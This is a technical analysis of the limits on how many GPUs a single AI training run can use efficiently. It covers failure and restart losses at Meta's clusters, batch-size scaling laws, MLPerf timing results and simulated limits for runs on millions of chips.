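Rabinovitsj, in *Resilient AI*, a set of slides from Meta, defines effective training time as one minus the share of the total time that goes into restarts and lost progress. If failures occur at random, with f failures per minute, R minutes per restart and c minutes between checkpoints, this share works out as

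useful share = f × c / [e^(f × R) × (e^(f × c) − 1)]

When failures are rare, the fraction of time spent on useful training is close to 1 − f × (R + c/2), where f is the failure rate, R is the restart time and c is the interval between checkpoints. Each failure loses R plus, on average, c/2 of work done since the last checkpoint. The next table uses the Llama failure rate. It excludes the time needed to save a checkpoint and counts every failure as stopping the whole run.

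| Restart time and checkpoint interval | Useful share, 16,384 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs | 1 million GPUs | Number of GPUs at which the run is fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes and 30 minutes | 87% | 42% | Almost none | 110,000 |
| 3 minutes and 10 minutes | 96% | 77% | 5% | 340,000 |
| 30 seconds and 1 minute | 99% | 97% | 72% | 2.8 million |

With 3-minute restarts and checkpoints every 10 minutes, a million GPUs would make less progress than 100,000. Failures can therefore limit the number of useful chips even when the batch is large enough to keep more of them busy. Restarting faster and checkpointing more often raises this limit considerably, so the limit depends more on recovery than on the number of failures alone.

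Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left failures out of their simulations and called the problem difficult but probably manageable at a million GPUs. The table supports that view only if recovery takes well under a minute, or if most of the run can continue while a few chips recover.

### Fault tolerance at Prometheus

Prometheus began with a much higher failure rate than the Llama run. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's own account of the cluster. A Russian summary, ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta✴, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов*, reports that the cluster initially had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs. Meta reduced this to about 11 within a year and is aiming for two.

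| | Interruptions per day for 8,000 GPUs | Time between interruptions, 100,000 GPUs | Time between interruptions, 1 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Prometheus at first | 1,000 | 7 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Prometheus a year later | 11 | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Meta's target | 2 | 58 minutes | 6 minutes |

Even after the improvement, the Prometheus rate per GPU was almost three times that of the Llama run. The two counts may not cover the same events, because the Prometheus figure includes almost any fault that forces a job back to its last checkpoint. Blackwell GPUs are also faster. One B200 has about 2.3 times the peak arithmetic throughput of an H100, and per unit of peak throughput the Prometheus rate is only about a quarter higher.

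The larger groups of tightly linked GPUs caused some of the problems. Each group of 72 GPUs has 5,184 signal connections, according to Hardwareluxx. ServerNews reports that even a slight loss of signal quality led to frequent recovery cycles on the links. Meta responded with continuous monitoring and with stress tests that find unreliable connections before a system enters service.

Meta also keeps eight of the 72 GPUs in each group as spares. When one of the 64 active GPUs fails, a spare can take over before the failed one is repaired, although the calculation still stops briefly. A run on N active GPUs therefore requires 1.125 × N installed GPUs. The loss is smaller for layouts that would have used only 64 GPUs per rack anyway, such as NVIDIA's expert-parallel layouts for DeepSeek-V3.

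ServerNews reports goodput, the useful share of computation, of more than 85% for the initial training of Meta's Muse Wonder model. At 85%, a three-month run has 76.5 productive days, which reduces the time available for each of 720,000 updates from 10.8 to 9.2 seconds. If goodput counts only active GPUs, not spares, the installed GPUs do about 76% of the work they could do if all were active and never interrupted.

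This goodput is more impressive the larger the run. At 11 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, a 15% loss allows about 20 minutes per interruption on 8,000 GPUs, but only about 95 seconds on 100,000. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates the whole cluster's capacity at 536,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 230,000 GPUs if each is equivalent to 2.3 H100s. At the same rate, a single run on all of them would be interrupted every 4.5 minutes.

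Runs of that size need a way to keep most chips working after a failure. At Prometheus, a fault stays within one replica while the others repeat the current step and continue. Each failure then delays the other replicas by at most one step, about 11 seconds in the example, instead of forcing a full restart. At Prometheus's current failure rate per GPU, repeated steps would take up to 2% of the time on 100,000 GPUs and up to 17% on a million.

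The failed replica is also missing until it recovers. Suppose each replica has 1,000 GPUs and takes 30 minutes to recover. At the Llama failure rate, about 1% of the replicas would be missing at any time, whether the run had 100,000 GPUs or a million. With 10,000 GPUs per replica, about 10% would be missing. Smaller replicas therefore make a run more resilient as well as simpler to organize, provided the model fits in each one.

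Other methods are designed to keep the replica running. Clockwork.io's software moves work from a failing GPU to another while training continues. NVIDIA's *Enhancing Goodput in Large-Scale LLM Training with Nonuniform Tensor Parallelism* describes an experimental method that lets a rack continue with fewer GPUs by redistributing its share of the weight matrices among those that remain. If one of 72 GPUs fails, the other 71 each have about 1.4% more work. The other racks would have to wait for the affected rack at every update, so the method can also give that rack more power to make up the difference.

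### Slow chips

A chip that runs slowly can be harder to notice than one that fails, because the run continues. The other chips wait for it before updating the weights, so one slow GPU can delay thousands. During the Llama run, Meta used tools to find such GPUs by checking which communication they delayed, according to Tom's Hardware. Temperature changes during the day also altered the run's speed by 1 to 2%.

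The chance of having at least one slow chip rises quickly with the size of the run. If one chip in 100,000 were taking 20% longer than normal at any given time, a run on 16,384 chips would contain a slow chip 15% of the time, a run on 100,000 chips 63% of the time, and a run on a million chips almost always. The average time per update would rise by about 3%, 13% and 20% respectively. Unlike restart losses, this loss levels off, because a run can never be slower than its slowest chip. Once operators find the slow chips, they can replace them with the same spare GPUs that replace failed ones.

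## Worked calculations for a published run and a 2026-sized run

Meta published the batch size, layout and speed of its Llama 3.1 405B run, so this 2024 run can serve as a check on the calculation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists three layouts on H100 GPUs, all with a batch of about 16 million tokens:

| GPUs | Tokens per sequence | TP | CP | PP | Replicas | Sequences per replica | TFLOP/s per GPU | Utilization |
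|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 32 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 128 | 16 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 380 | 38% |

If the batch is 16,777,216 tokens, the nearest power of two, it contains 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens. If each sequence is one microbatch and each replica processes 16 of them, the batch is enough for 128 replicas. Each replica has 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs, so the formula gives 16,384 GPUs, the number in the second row.

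The match shows only that the formula counts chips correctly. A better test is whether 16,384 GPUs was close to the point where adding more would have stopped helping.

### How close Llama's layout was to its limit

Going from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs with the same batch lowered the speed per GPU by 7%, so twice as many GPUs finished an update 1.86 times as fast. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the loss to the smaller number of sequences per replica. The idle-time formula for interleaved pipelines predicts a similar loss, 5% if each GPU's layers are divided into eight pieces and 10% if they are divided into four. Meta could not have used more than about eight pieces, because each GPU held only about eight of the model's 126 layers.

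Doubling the GPUs again, to 32,768, would have helped much less. Each replica would have had eight sequences for 16 pipeline stages, so at least half the stages would have been idle at any moment. By the same reasoning, an update would have taken only 6 to 10% less time. Meta modified its schedule so that a replica could run with fewer microbatches than stages, but the idle stages would still have had no work. With this batch size and without splitting sequences, 16,384 GPUs was close to the practical limit.

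Splitting the sequences raises that limit, as the third layout shows. Late in training, Meta lengthened the sequences in six steps to 131,072 tokens, over a stage that used about 800 billion tokens. A batch then held only 128 sequences. Without context parallelism, at 16 sequences per replica, that is enough for eight replicas, or 1,024 GPUs. Meta instead divided each sequence among 16 groups of GPUs, which kept all 16,384 GPUs in use at 38% utilization. Each group again processed 8,192 tokens per pass.

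### Llama with a larger batch

Meta's compute budget of 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens for 405 billion parameters. Zhang's law gives a batch of 28.2 million tokens for that amount of data, if the developer accepts 20% extra data. With the rest of the layout unchanged, the number of GPUs is

N = 28.2 million / (8,192 × 16) × 128 ≈ 27,500

The mistaken coefficient of 22.91 would give 35,500. The Cerebras law, at the same 20% threshold, gives 24.1 million tokens and 23,500 GPUs.

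Meta's cluster had eight groups of 3,072 GPUs, or 24,576 GPUs, and the run used up to 16,384 of them. Filling the cluster with the same layout would have required a batch of 25.2 million tokens, which is within the range of the two laws. At 400 TFLOP/s per GPU, the published run needed 67 days of computing. Under the Cerebras law, the larger batch would have required about 6% more data, and 24,576 GPUs would have finished in about 47 days. The laws suggest that Meta could have used the whole cluster with a modest increase in data, but Meta's choice of 16,384 GPUs does not confirm the laws, because the company could have had other uses for the rest.

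Meta also used smaller batches early in the run for stability. It began with batches of 4 million tokens in sequences of 4,096, moved to 8 million in sequences of 8,192 after training on 252 million tokens, and moved to 16 million after 2.87 trillion. Both smaller batches contained about 1,024 sequences. At 16 sequences per replica, they could keep at most 8,192 GPUs busy, so the ceiling was half its later level for roughly the first fifth of the training data.

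If each pass shrinks from 8,192 tokens to the H100's theoretical minimum of 591, a batch of 28.2 million tokens could supply about 191,000 GPUs with two microbatches per stage. The model and batch are the same as in the 27,500-GPU case, and only the assumption about how finely the batch is divided has changed.

### An assumed run on 50 trillion tokens

The second example is a mixture-of-experts run of a size that a leading developer might attempt in 2026. None of its inputs describes an actual run:

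| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Data a small-batch run would need | 50 trillion tokens | Assumed |
| Batch | 48.7 million tokens | Zhang's law with 20% extra data, extrapolated to 2,000 times the data in its experiments |
| Data processed | 60 trillion tokens | 50 trillion plus 20% |
| Parameters active for each token | 400 billion | Assumed; affects only the duration |
| Sequence length | 8,192 tokens | Assumed |
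| Microbatches per pipeline stage | 2 | Theoretical minimum for a schedule without idle time |
| Speed per chip | 1,060 TFLOP/s | Measured by Fan and colleagues on 12,288 GB300s, with a different layout |
| Useful share of the time | 85% | Goodput reported for Meta's Muse Wonder |
| Load on the experts | Even | Assumed |

The number of experts and the pipeline depth cancel out, so the number of chips is B × TP / (2b), where b is the number of tokens in each pass. The table varies only TP and b. Its 600-token rows assume that context parallelism splits each sequence into about 14 parts.

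| TP | Tokens per pass | Chips | Batch tokens per chip | Time to train the assumed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 23,800 | 2,048 | 78 days |
| 64 | 8,192 | 190,000 | 256 | 10 days |
| 72 | 8,192 | 214,000 | 228 | 9 days |
| 8 | 600 | 325,000 | 150 | 6 days |
| 64 | 600 | 2.6 million | 19 | 17 hours |
| 72 | 600 | 2.9 million | 17 | 15 hours |

For the same model and batch size, splitting the sequences multiplies the number of chips by almost 14, and raising TP from 8 to 64 or 72 multiplies it by eight or nine. Together, these two changes account for the range from 24,000 chips to nearly 3 million.

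The times assume that every chip sustains 1,060 TFLOP/s, which is very optimistic for the lower rows. Even so, they show that most of these chips are unnecessary for the assumed model if three months is an acceptable duration, since about 20,600 chips would finish the run in 90 days. Keeping 2.9 million chips busy for 90 days on the same 60 trillion tokens would take a model with about 57 trillion active parameters.

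### Which of these layouts exist

The first row resembles Llama's layout, with the same TP and the same 8,192 tokens per pass but 45% more chips. However, Llama was a dense model, and mixture-of-experts runs usually split their matrices less. In NVIDIA's 12,288-GPU test, each GPU processed a whole 8,192-token sequence without pipeline or tensor parallelism. At one sequence per GPU, a batch of 48.7 million tokens can supply only about 5,900 GPUs. Supplying about 25,000 would require a batch of 206 million tokens, which, under the Cerebras law, would double the data needed.

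TP 64 to 72 requires much wider matrices than current mixture-of-experts models have. On a GB200 rack, a square piece of a matrix needs sides of at least 3,330 to keep communication from slowing the arithmetic. Llama 3.1 405B's largest matrices in each layer measure 16,384 × 53,248, enough for 78 such pieces, or for 32 if the developer cuts them only along the longer side. A dense model of that width could therefore barely reach TP 72 in theory. An expert in DeepSeek-V3 measures 7,168 × 2,048, and one in NVIDIA's 2-trillion-parameter model measures 3,072 × 10,240. Under the same limits, the developer could cut these into only about four and six pieces, respectively, even along the longer side.

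NVIDIA's tests divide the shared weights 64 ways, but this does not count as TP 64 because each GPU gathers the full matrix before it multiplies.

Fan and colleagues derive the tensor-parallel degree that minimizes communication time when GPUs gather every weight in this way:

t = √(1.2 × (h′ / s) × (B_t / B_c))

Here h′ is the inner width of the layer, s is the number of tokens per GPU, and B_t and B_c are the bandwidths for exchanging partial results and weights, respectively. For a width of 10,240 and equally fast links, the best degree of tensor parallelism is 1.2 at 8,192 tokens per GPU and 4.5 at 600. Having fewer tokens per GPU raises the best degree, but not nearly enough to justify a degree of 64 at this width.

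The 600-token rows are even further from practice. NVIDIA's million-token sequences still left each GPU with 8,192 tokens, and its DeepSeek-V4-Pro test lost over a third of its speed at 4,096. Small passes also make it harder to hide the gradient exchange behind computation. When every chip in the rack holds a different part of the weights, a GB200 with a 50-gigabyte-per-second connection to other racks needs about 45,000 tokens per replica per update to hide the exchange. With two microbatches of 600 tokens per stage, reaching that total takes at least 38 pipeline stages.

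The last two rows require both 600-token passes and TP 64, and nobody has demonstrated either in a training run of this kind. The first row is a plausible engineering target, while the 2.9 million figure is an arithmetic upper bound that leaves out most practical losses.

The chip count in every row could be higher or lower, depending on the useful batch size. If the useful batch stopped growing at the 16.8 million tokens measured on OLMo, the range would fall to between 8,200 and 1 million chips. If the developer were willing to train on twice the minimum data, the range under the Cerebras law would rise to between 100,000 and 12 million chips.

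### NVIDIA's 12,288-GPU test

The scaling efficiency of 98.2% that Fan and colleagues report for the 2-trillion-parameter model comes from a weak-scaling test, in which the batch grows with the number of chips so that each chip always has the same amount of work:

| GB300 GPUs | Tokens per batch | TFLOP/s per GPU | All GPUs, million TFLOP/s | Scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 33.6 million | 1,079 | 4.42 | – |
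| 8,192 | 67.1 million | 1,084 | 8.88 | 100.5% |
| 12,288 | 100.7 million | 1,060 | 13.03 | 98.2% |

The test is good evidence that hardware and software can handle training at this size. The largest configuration did about twice as much arithmetic per second as Llama's 16,384 H100s, although at lower precision, and did so without artificially balancing the load across experts. The software contributed a good deal to this result. When smaller weak-scaling tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, NVIDIA's new software kept 98.2% of its speed per GPU, while the earlier software kept 79.3%.

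The larger batch also needs more data, which reduces the time saved. For a run that needs 15 trillion tokens with small batches, the Cerebras law implies 44% more data at 100.7 million tokens per batch than at 33.6 million. Three times as many GPUs would then finish the run about twice as fast, for an efficiency of 68% instead of 98%. For a 50-trillion-token run, the extra data would be 28% and the efficiency 77%.

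Fan and colleagues did compare training losses, but on a 32-billion-parameter model with batches of 768 sequences, or 6.3 million tokens. Over 1 trillion tokens, the validation loss was on average within 0.16% of the loss with an older layout. This supports the claim that the new software trains correctly, but it is not evidence about batches of 100 million tokens, which are 16 times as large.

### Time to reach a fixed target

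MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed level of quality. This time reflects both losses, since it increases if chips sit idle or the batch wastes data. The largest test uses DeepSeek-V3, which activates 37 billion parameters per token (MLCommons, 2026).

These are times in minutes for that test, from the June 2026 round (6.0) and the November round (6.1):

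| Chip and round | 256 chips | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 10,240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, 6.0 | – | 27.61 | – | 7.84 | 4.83 | 3.34 | – |
| GB300, 6.0 | – | – | – | 5.54 | 3.09 | 2.02 | – |
| GB300, 6.1 | 31.96 | – | 8.03 | – | – | 1.53 | 1.38 |
| Google Ironwood TPU, 6.1 | – | – | – | 5.03 | 2.62 | 1.70 | – |
| Nvidia Rubin, 6.1 | 16.12 | – | 4.14 | – | – | – | – |

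The GB200 times come from Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0*, which mislabels minutes as seconds. For 4,096 GB200s, Hardwareluxx lists 4.83 minutes and Wccftech lists 4.38, so one outlet probably swapped two digits. The cloud company CoreWeave gives the June GB300 times in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026). The November times come from IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* and Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*.

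Up to about 1,000 chips, training speed rises almost in proportion to the number of chips. Four times as many Rubin GPUs were 3.9 times as fast, and the two smallest GB300 systems, which came from different submitters, also differ in speed by nearly a factor of four. Beyond that, the returns fall. Going from 2,048 to 8,192 GB300s made CoreWeave's training 2.7 times as fast, an efficiency of 69%, although CoreWeave describes its results as near-linear. Google reports 96% efficiency for its TPUs up to 4,096 chips, but doubling to 8,192 made training only 1.54 times as fast, so the efficiency from 2,048 to 8,192 chips was 74%.

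In the November round, increasing the number of GB300s by 25%, from 8,192 to 10,240, reduced the time to reach the target by 10%. The largest system used 72% more total GPU time to reach the target than the 1,024-GPU system.

Better software mattered more than that last step. On 8,192 GB300s, the best time fell by 24% between June and November, from 2.02 to 1.53 minutes. Hardwareluxx puts NVIDIA's gains from software at 20 to 85% across the benchmarks. For the June round, NVIDIA had already made each entire update run without waiting for the host processors, whose delays can cascade on clusters of more than 2,000 GPUs.

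### Separating wasted data from lost speed

The times do not reveal how much of the loss comes from extra data and how much from slower chips. A simple curve fits the GB300 results from November fairly well:

minutes = 7,607 / N + 0.60

The two constants come from the times for 1,024 and 8,192 GPUs. The curve gives 30.3 minutes for 256 GPUs and 1.34 minutes for 10,240, within about 5% of the measured 31.96 and 1.38 minutes. On this curve, a run on 12,650 GPUs would use twice the minimum total GPU time, and no number of GPUs could finish in less than 36 seconds.

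Two different explanations could produce the same curve. Suppose the submitters enlarged the batch in proportion to the number of GPUs and each update took equally long. The number of updates would then follow the 2018 trade-off formula, which has a part that shrinks as the batch grows and a fixed part. Suppose instead that the batch stayed the same. The number of updates would not change, but each update would include arithmetic that more GPUs can share and delays that adding GPUs doesn't shorten. Telling the explanations apart would require the batch size and the number of updates for each result.

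Slower chips probably cause little of the loss up to 1,024 GPUs, because GB300s kept 98.5% of their speed at that size in NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 test. Above that size, both effects seem likely to contribute, since speed fell 8% in NVIDIA's fixed-batch test on 12,288 GPUs.

One set of HPE submissions shows how much the batch can matter. HPE says in the MLCommons document that it trained Llama 3.1 405B to the benchmark's target on a single GB300 rack. The first attempt took 475 minutes. Shortening the warmup, the early period in which the learning rate rises, to 150 updates cut this to 158 minutes. Using both a shorter warmup and a smaller batch cut it to 50. All the attempts used the same hardware, so most of the GPU time in the first was unnecessary. HPE does not separate the effect of the batch from that of the warmup.

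The benchmark's ceiling does not apply to a complete run, because the benchmark covers only a small part of training. Even at NVIDIA's record speed of 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU, 256 GB300s would process about 3.6 billion tokens in 31.96 minutes, thousands of times fewer than a full run. A two-minute test and a three-month run may also differ in which delays matter and which batch size works best.

### The largest documented run

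The largest well-documented number of chips in a single training job in 2025 or 2026 is 12,288 GB300s, in a test by Fan and colleagues. The test measured training speed on a full-size model and did not train it to completion. The largest MLPerf result used 10,240 GB300s and reached a quality target, but covered only a short stretch of training. Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 16,384 H100s in 2024, used the most physical chips of these examples and was the only complete production run.

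According to Hardwareluxx, SpaceX's Colossus 2 cluster has 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, 45 times as many chips as NVIDIA used in its test. Some developers have probably trained on more than 16,384 chips since 2024, but a cluster's size is poor evidence of this because operators can divide a cluster among several training runs, experiments and services for users. Testing the chip ceiling would require a report that names the run and gives the number of chips that contributed to the same weight update, preferably with the batch size.

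## The ceiling for runs larger than any yet made

The largest documented run used 16,384 chips, so a ceiling for runs on millions of chips has to come from calculation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulation for this purpose in 2024. They found that three-month runs on H100s stop scaling efficiently at about 2 × 10^28 floating-point operations (FLOP) for dense models and 7 × 10^28 for mixture-of-experts models. The dense limit is about 40 times the training compute of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, going by the comparison in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

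### How the simulation works

The simulation uses fixed rules to work out the model's dimensions, training data and batch size from a given amount of training compute. For a given number of GPUs, it tries every way of combining data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism and keeps the fastest. An outer search looks for the smallest cluster that can finish training in three months.

For each layout, the simulation estimates how long one update takes. A matrix multiplication takes as long as its arithmetic or its slowest memory transfer, whichever is longer, plus a fixed starting delay. The simulation then adds pipeline idle time and any communication that cannot overlap with computation, and multiplies the total by the number of updates.

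At large scale, the fastest layouts split the work along every dimension at once, because cutting a matrix along only one side leaves thin pieces that need a lot of data for little arithmetic. If only network traffic mattered, the best tensor-parallel degree would grow as the square root of the number of GPUs, and the data- and pipeline-parallel degrees would each grow as the fourth root.

The simulated hardware consists of eight-GPU servers on a flat InfiniBand network, with clock speeds that the GPUs sustained in tests. For a dense run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP, the scaling rules imply these values:

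| Input | Rule | Value for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data | 20 training tokens per parameter | 12.9 trillion parameters, 258 trillion tokens |
| Batch size | 4.2 million tokens at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, growing as the sixth root of compute | 27 million tokens |
| Number of blocks | Grows as the 0.375th power of the number of entries in a weight matrix | About 590 |
| Weight matrices | One side four times as long as the other | About 52,000 × 210,000 |

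The simulation leaves out hardware failures, the arithmetic attention needs to compare tokens, and uneven loads on experts. It also assumes that the GPUs have enough memory to store all intermediate results and that batches of the chosen size waste no data. All these simplifications make the limit too high.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph place the limit where utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. Larger runs remain possible, but each needs more than a proportional increase in GPUs. These are the limits for three generations of Nvidia GPUs, with the number of GPUs each run would need at their peak 16-bit rate:

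| GPU | Dense limit, FLOP | GPUs | Mixture-of-experts limit, FLOP | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10^27 | 3.1 million | 2 × 10^27 | 2.1 million |
| A100 | 3 × 10^28 | 12 million | 2 × 10^29 | 82 million |
| H100 | 2 × 10^28 | 2.6 million | 7 × 10^28 | 9 million |

### From FLOP to chips

An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and 90 days contain 7.78 million seconds. A dense run at the limit therefore needs

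2 × 10^28 / (10^15 × 7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 2.6 million H100s

if every GPU runs at its peak rate. At half of peak, it needs 5.1 million. The 80% threshold does not mean 80% of peak, because even a single GPU falls short of its peak rate. If one GPU could sustain 70%, the threshold would be 56% of peak and the run would need 4.6 million H100s.

A worked example supports a figure closer to half of peak. In *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) used the same model to estimate the largest run that the GPUs of 2012 could have supported. They got 10^26 FLOP on about 16 million GTX 580s, arranged as 1,024 × 32 × 512 for data, pipeline and tensor parallelism. At peak speed, 8 million would have been enough, so the simulated GPUs averaged about half their peak rate.

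Renting 5.1 million H100s for three months would cost about $39 billion at the 2024 price of $3.50 per GPU-hour that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite. The chips would need about 8.7 gigawatts at 1,700 watts each, the figure in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. That report projects that runs supplied by local power will reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, so this run would probably have to span several sites, whereas the simulation assumes a single flat network. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama run, it would be interrupted about every 36 seconds.

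Each of the run's 9.7 million updates could take at most 0.8 seconds. Exchanging 8-bit gradients between sites through one 51.2-terabit switch would take about 4 seconds, so the sites would need several such switches in parallel. Epoch AI considers links of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second achievable by 2030, which would cut the exchange to 0.05 seconds or less.

### Why the limit depends on the square of batch size over depth

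A shorter calculation gives almost the same limit. It applies the earlier chip formula to whole servers and a dense model with P parameters and L blocks:

N = B × P / (4 × L × d′² × b′)

where d′ and b′ are again the smallest efficient matrix side and number of tokens per pass. If each server performs F operations per second for a time t, the cluster can supply N × F × t. Training on 20 tokens per parameter requires 120 × P² operations. Setting the two equal gives the largest model:

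P = (B / L) × F × t / (480 × d′² × b′)

With a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks, and the values for H100 servers (d′ = 26,400 and b′ = 591), the largest model has about 12.5 trillion parameters and takes 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP to train. Training it would use about 302,000 servers, or 2.4 million H100s at peak, close to the 2.6 million calculated from the simulation's limit.

The 100-block model has matrices of about 125,000 × 500,000, while the simulated model is narrower but almost six times as deep. The two calculations still agree on the limit because the models have a similar number of batch tokens per block, at 40,000 and 45,000. Their agreement checks the algebra but is weak evidence about real runs, because both calculations rest on the same assumptions.

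Doubling B/L doubles the size of the largest model. That model also needs twice as much training data, so the largest run takes four times the compute and uses four times as many chips. With the original model, doubling the batch would only double the number of usable chips. The rest of the gain comes from the larger model's wider matrices, which can be split across more chips.

The length of the run has a similar effect. According to Epoch AI, training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and could reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. In this calculation, a nine-month deadline allows a model three times as large, trained with nine times the compute on three times as many chips. If the model and dataset were fixed, the longer deadline would instead reduce the number of chips needed.

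### Sensitivity to the batch-size law

The simulation's batch-size rule is based on a conjecture that the critical batch size grows as the avoidable part of the loss shrinks. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined this conjecture with DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, which relates loss to model size and data, and derived a critical batch size that grows with the sixth root of compute.

For 258 trillion training tokens, Zhang's law, published days before the simulation, gives a batch of about 105 million tokens, four times the simulated batch. With this law, Epoch AI found that utilization starts to fall only at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. With DeepSeek's law, it starts to fall at 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

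| Batch-size assumption | Limit for dense runs, FLOP | H100s at peak | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops growing at 16.8 million tokens | About 10^28 | 1.3 million | 180 trillion |
| Sixth root of compute | 2 × 10^28 | 2.6 million | 260 trillion |
| Zhang's law | 3 × 10^30 | 390 million | 3,200 trillion |
| DeepSeek's law | 3 × 10^33 | 390 billion | 100,000 trillion |

The first row applies the short formula to the level at which batch growth stopped in the OLMo measurements. The others are simulation results.

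The differences are so large because the gains compound. A larger limit permits a larger run, which can use a larger batch, which raises the limit again. If batch size grows as compute to the power x and depth as compute to the power y, the short formula's limit for a constant B/L, expressed as a multiple of a reference run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, must be raised to the power 1 / (1 − 2(x − y)).

For DeepSeek's law, x − y is about 0.2 and the power is 1.67, which raises the limit from 67,000 times the reference run to about 110 million times, or 3 × 10^31 FLOP. The limit in the full simulation is another two orders of magnitude higher. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this scenario rather optimistic.

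The baseline may be conservative. At this scale, under the Cerebras law, a 27-million-token batch would need only about 6% more data than very small batches. But 258 trillion tokens is 10,000 times as much data as Zhang and colleagues used, and the OLMo results suggest that growth could stop much earlier. A limit of a few times 10^28 FLOP is therefore easier to defend than one of 10^30, although the published batch-size laws do not rule out the higher figure.

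### Weak evidence on model depth

Halving the model's depth has the same effect on the formula as doubling the batch, so it would roughly quadruple the largest run. But researchers have studied depth much less than batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph inferred their rule from the models DeepMind trained for the Chinchilla study, in which the number of layers grew as about the 0.27th power of the parameter count.

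That curve accounts for 94.7% of the variation in depth, but only because it describes how DeepMind chose to build its models. DeepMind did not test whether other shapes would have performed better, so the curve cannot show how much worse a shallower model would perform.

The extrapolation is also uncertain. For a model with 12.9 trillion parameters, the fitted curve gives about 300 layers, while the simulation's rule gives 590. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph attribute the mismatch between the rules to attention weights, which their simplified model leaves out. Using 300 layers instead of 590 would roughly quadruple the limit.

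Epoch AI cites experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with only a small loss of performance. This suggests that some models are deeper than necessary, but a model trained with half the layers from the start might not perform as well as one pruned after training.

### Faster links and lower latency

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated H100s with better connections. In their low-latency case, all delays are a tenth as long. In the global NVLink case, any number of GPUs can communicate at the speed of the links inside a server.

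| Hardware | Dense limit, FLOP | Gain over the baseline | Mixture-of-experts limit, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 baseline | 2 × 10^28 | – | 7 × 10^28 |
| Low latency | 1 × 10^29 | 5 times | 7 × 10^28 |
| Global NVLink | 4 × 10^29 | 20 times | 7 × 10^29 |
| Global NVLink and low latency | 5 × 10^31 | 2,500 times | 1 × 10^32 |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and low latency | 9 × 10^31 | 4,500 times | 6 × 10^32 |

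Faster links and shorter delays help much more together than separately, because removing one bottleneck leaves the other in place. Lower latency alone does nothing for mixture-of-experts models. For dense models, the combined gain is more than three orders of magnitude, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph write in their conclusion that better interconnects might add two at most. They describe the combined case as perhaps unrealistically optimistic. A run at its limit would need about 6.4 billion H100s at peak.

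Even a 10^30 FLOP training run would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, by their estimate. Cost could therefore limit a developer before data movement does.

### Rack-scale systems

The simulation predates the widespread use of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. The short formula can show roughly what they change. If d′ and b′ are at the minimums set by network and memory bandwidth, the compute of the largest run is proportional to

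G² × w⁴ × m² / f⁴

Here G is the number of GPUs in a server or rack. For each GPU, w is the bandwidth to the outside network, m is the memory bandwidth, and f is the arithmetic rate.

The simulated limit is lower for H100s than for A100s because an H100 server does 3.2 times as much arithmetic as an A100 server, but its network is only twice as fast and its memory 2.2 times as fast.

Going from 8 GPUs to a rack of 72 raises G² by a factor of 81. The GB200 also has 2.3 times the arithmetic rate and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth, but the same 50 gigabytes per second to the outside network. Together, these raise the limit about 17-fold, to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, or 18 million GB200s at their peak 16-bit rate.

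With 100 gigabytes per second per GPU, as on the GB300, the formula would allow another 16-fold increase, but fixed delays would become the bottleneck first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a latency of 9 microseconds limits efficient runs to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

Lower precision can cancel these gains. If multiplication uses 8 bits but storage and communication still use 16, f doubles and the limit falls 16-fold, back to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Only about 580,000 GPUs can then run efficiently. Storing and sending more of the data in 8 bits would recover part of the loss. These estimates keep B/L at 40,000 and assume that communication and arithmetic overlap perfectly, so the direction and rough size of the change are more reliable than the exact limits.

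Epoch AI's article on decentralized training estimates that 10 gigawatts could power about 51,000 GB200 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs, with a combined peak of 2 × 10^22 FLOP per second. At 30% utilization, a training run using all of them would complete 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. This total is well below the 16-bit limit but 2.5 times the 8-bit limit, so whether 30% is realistic depends partly on how much of the communication also uses lower precision.

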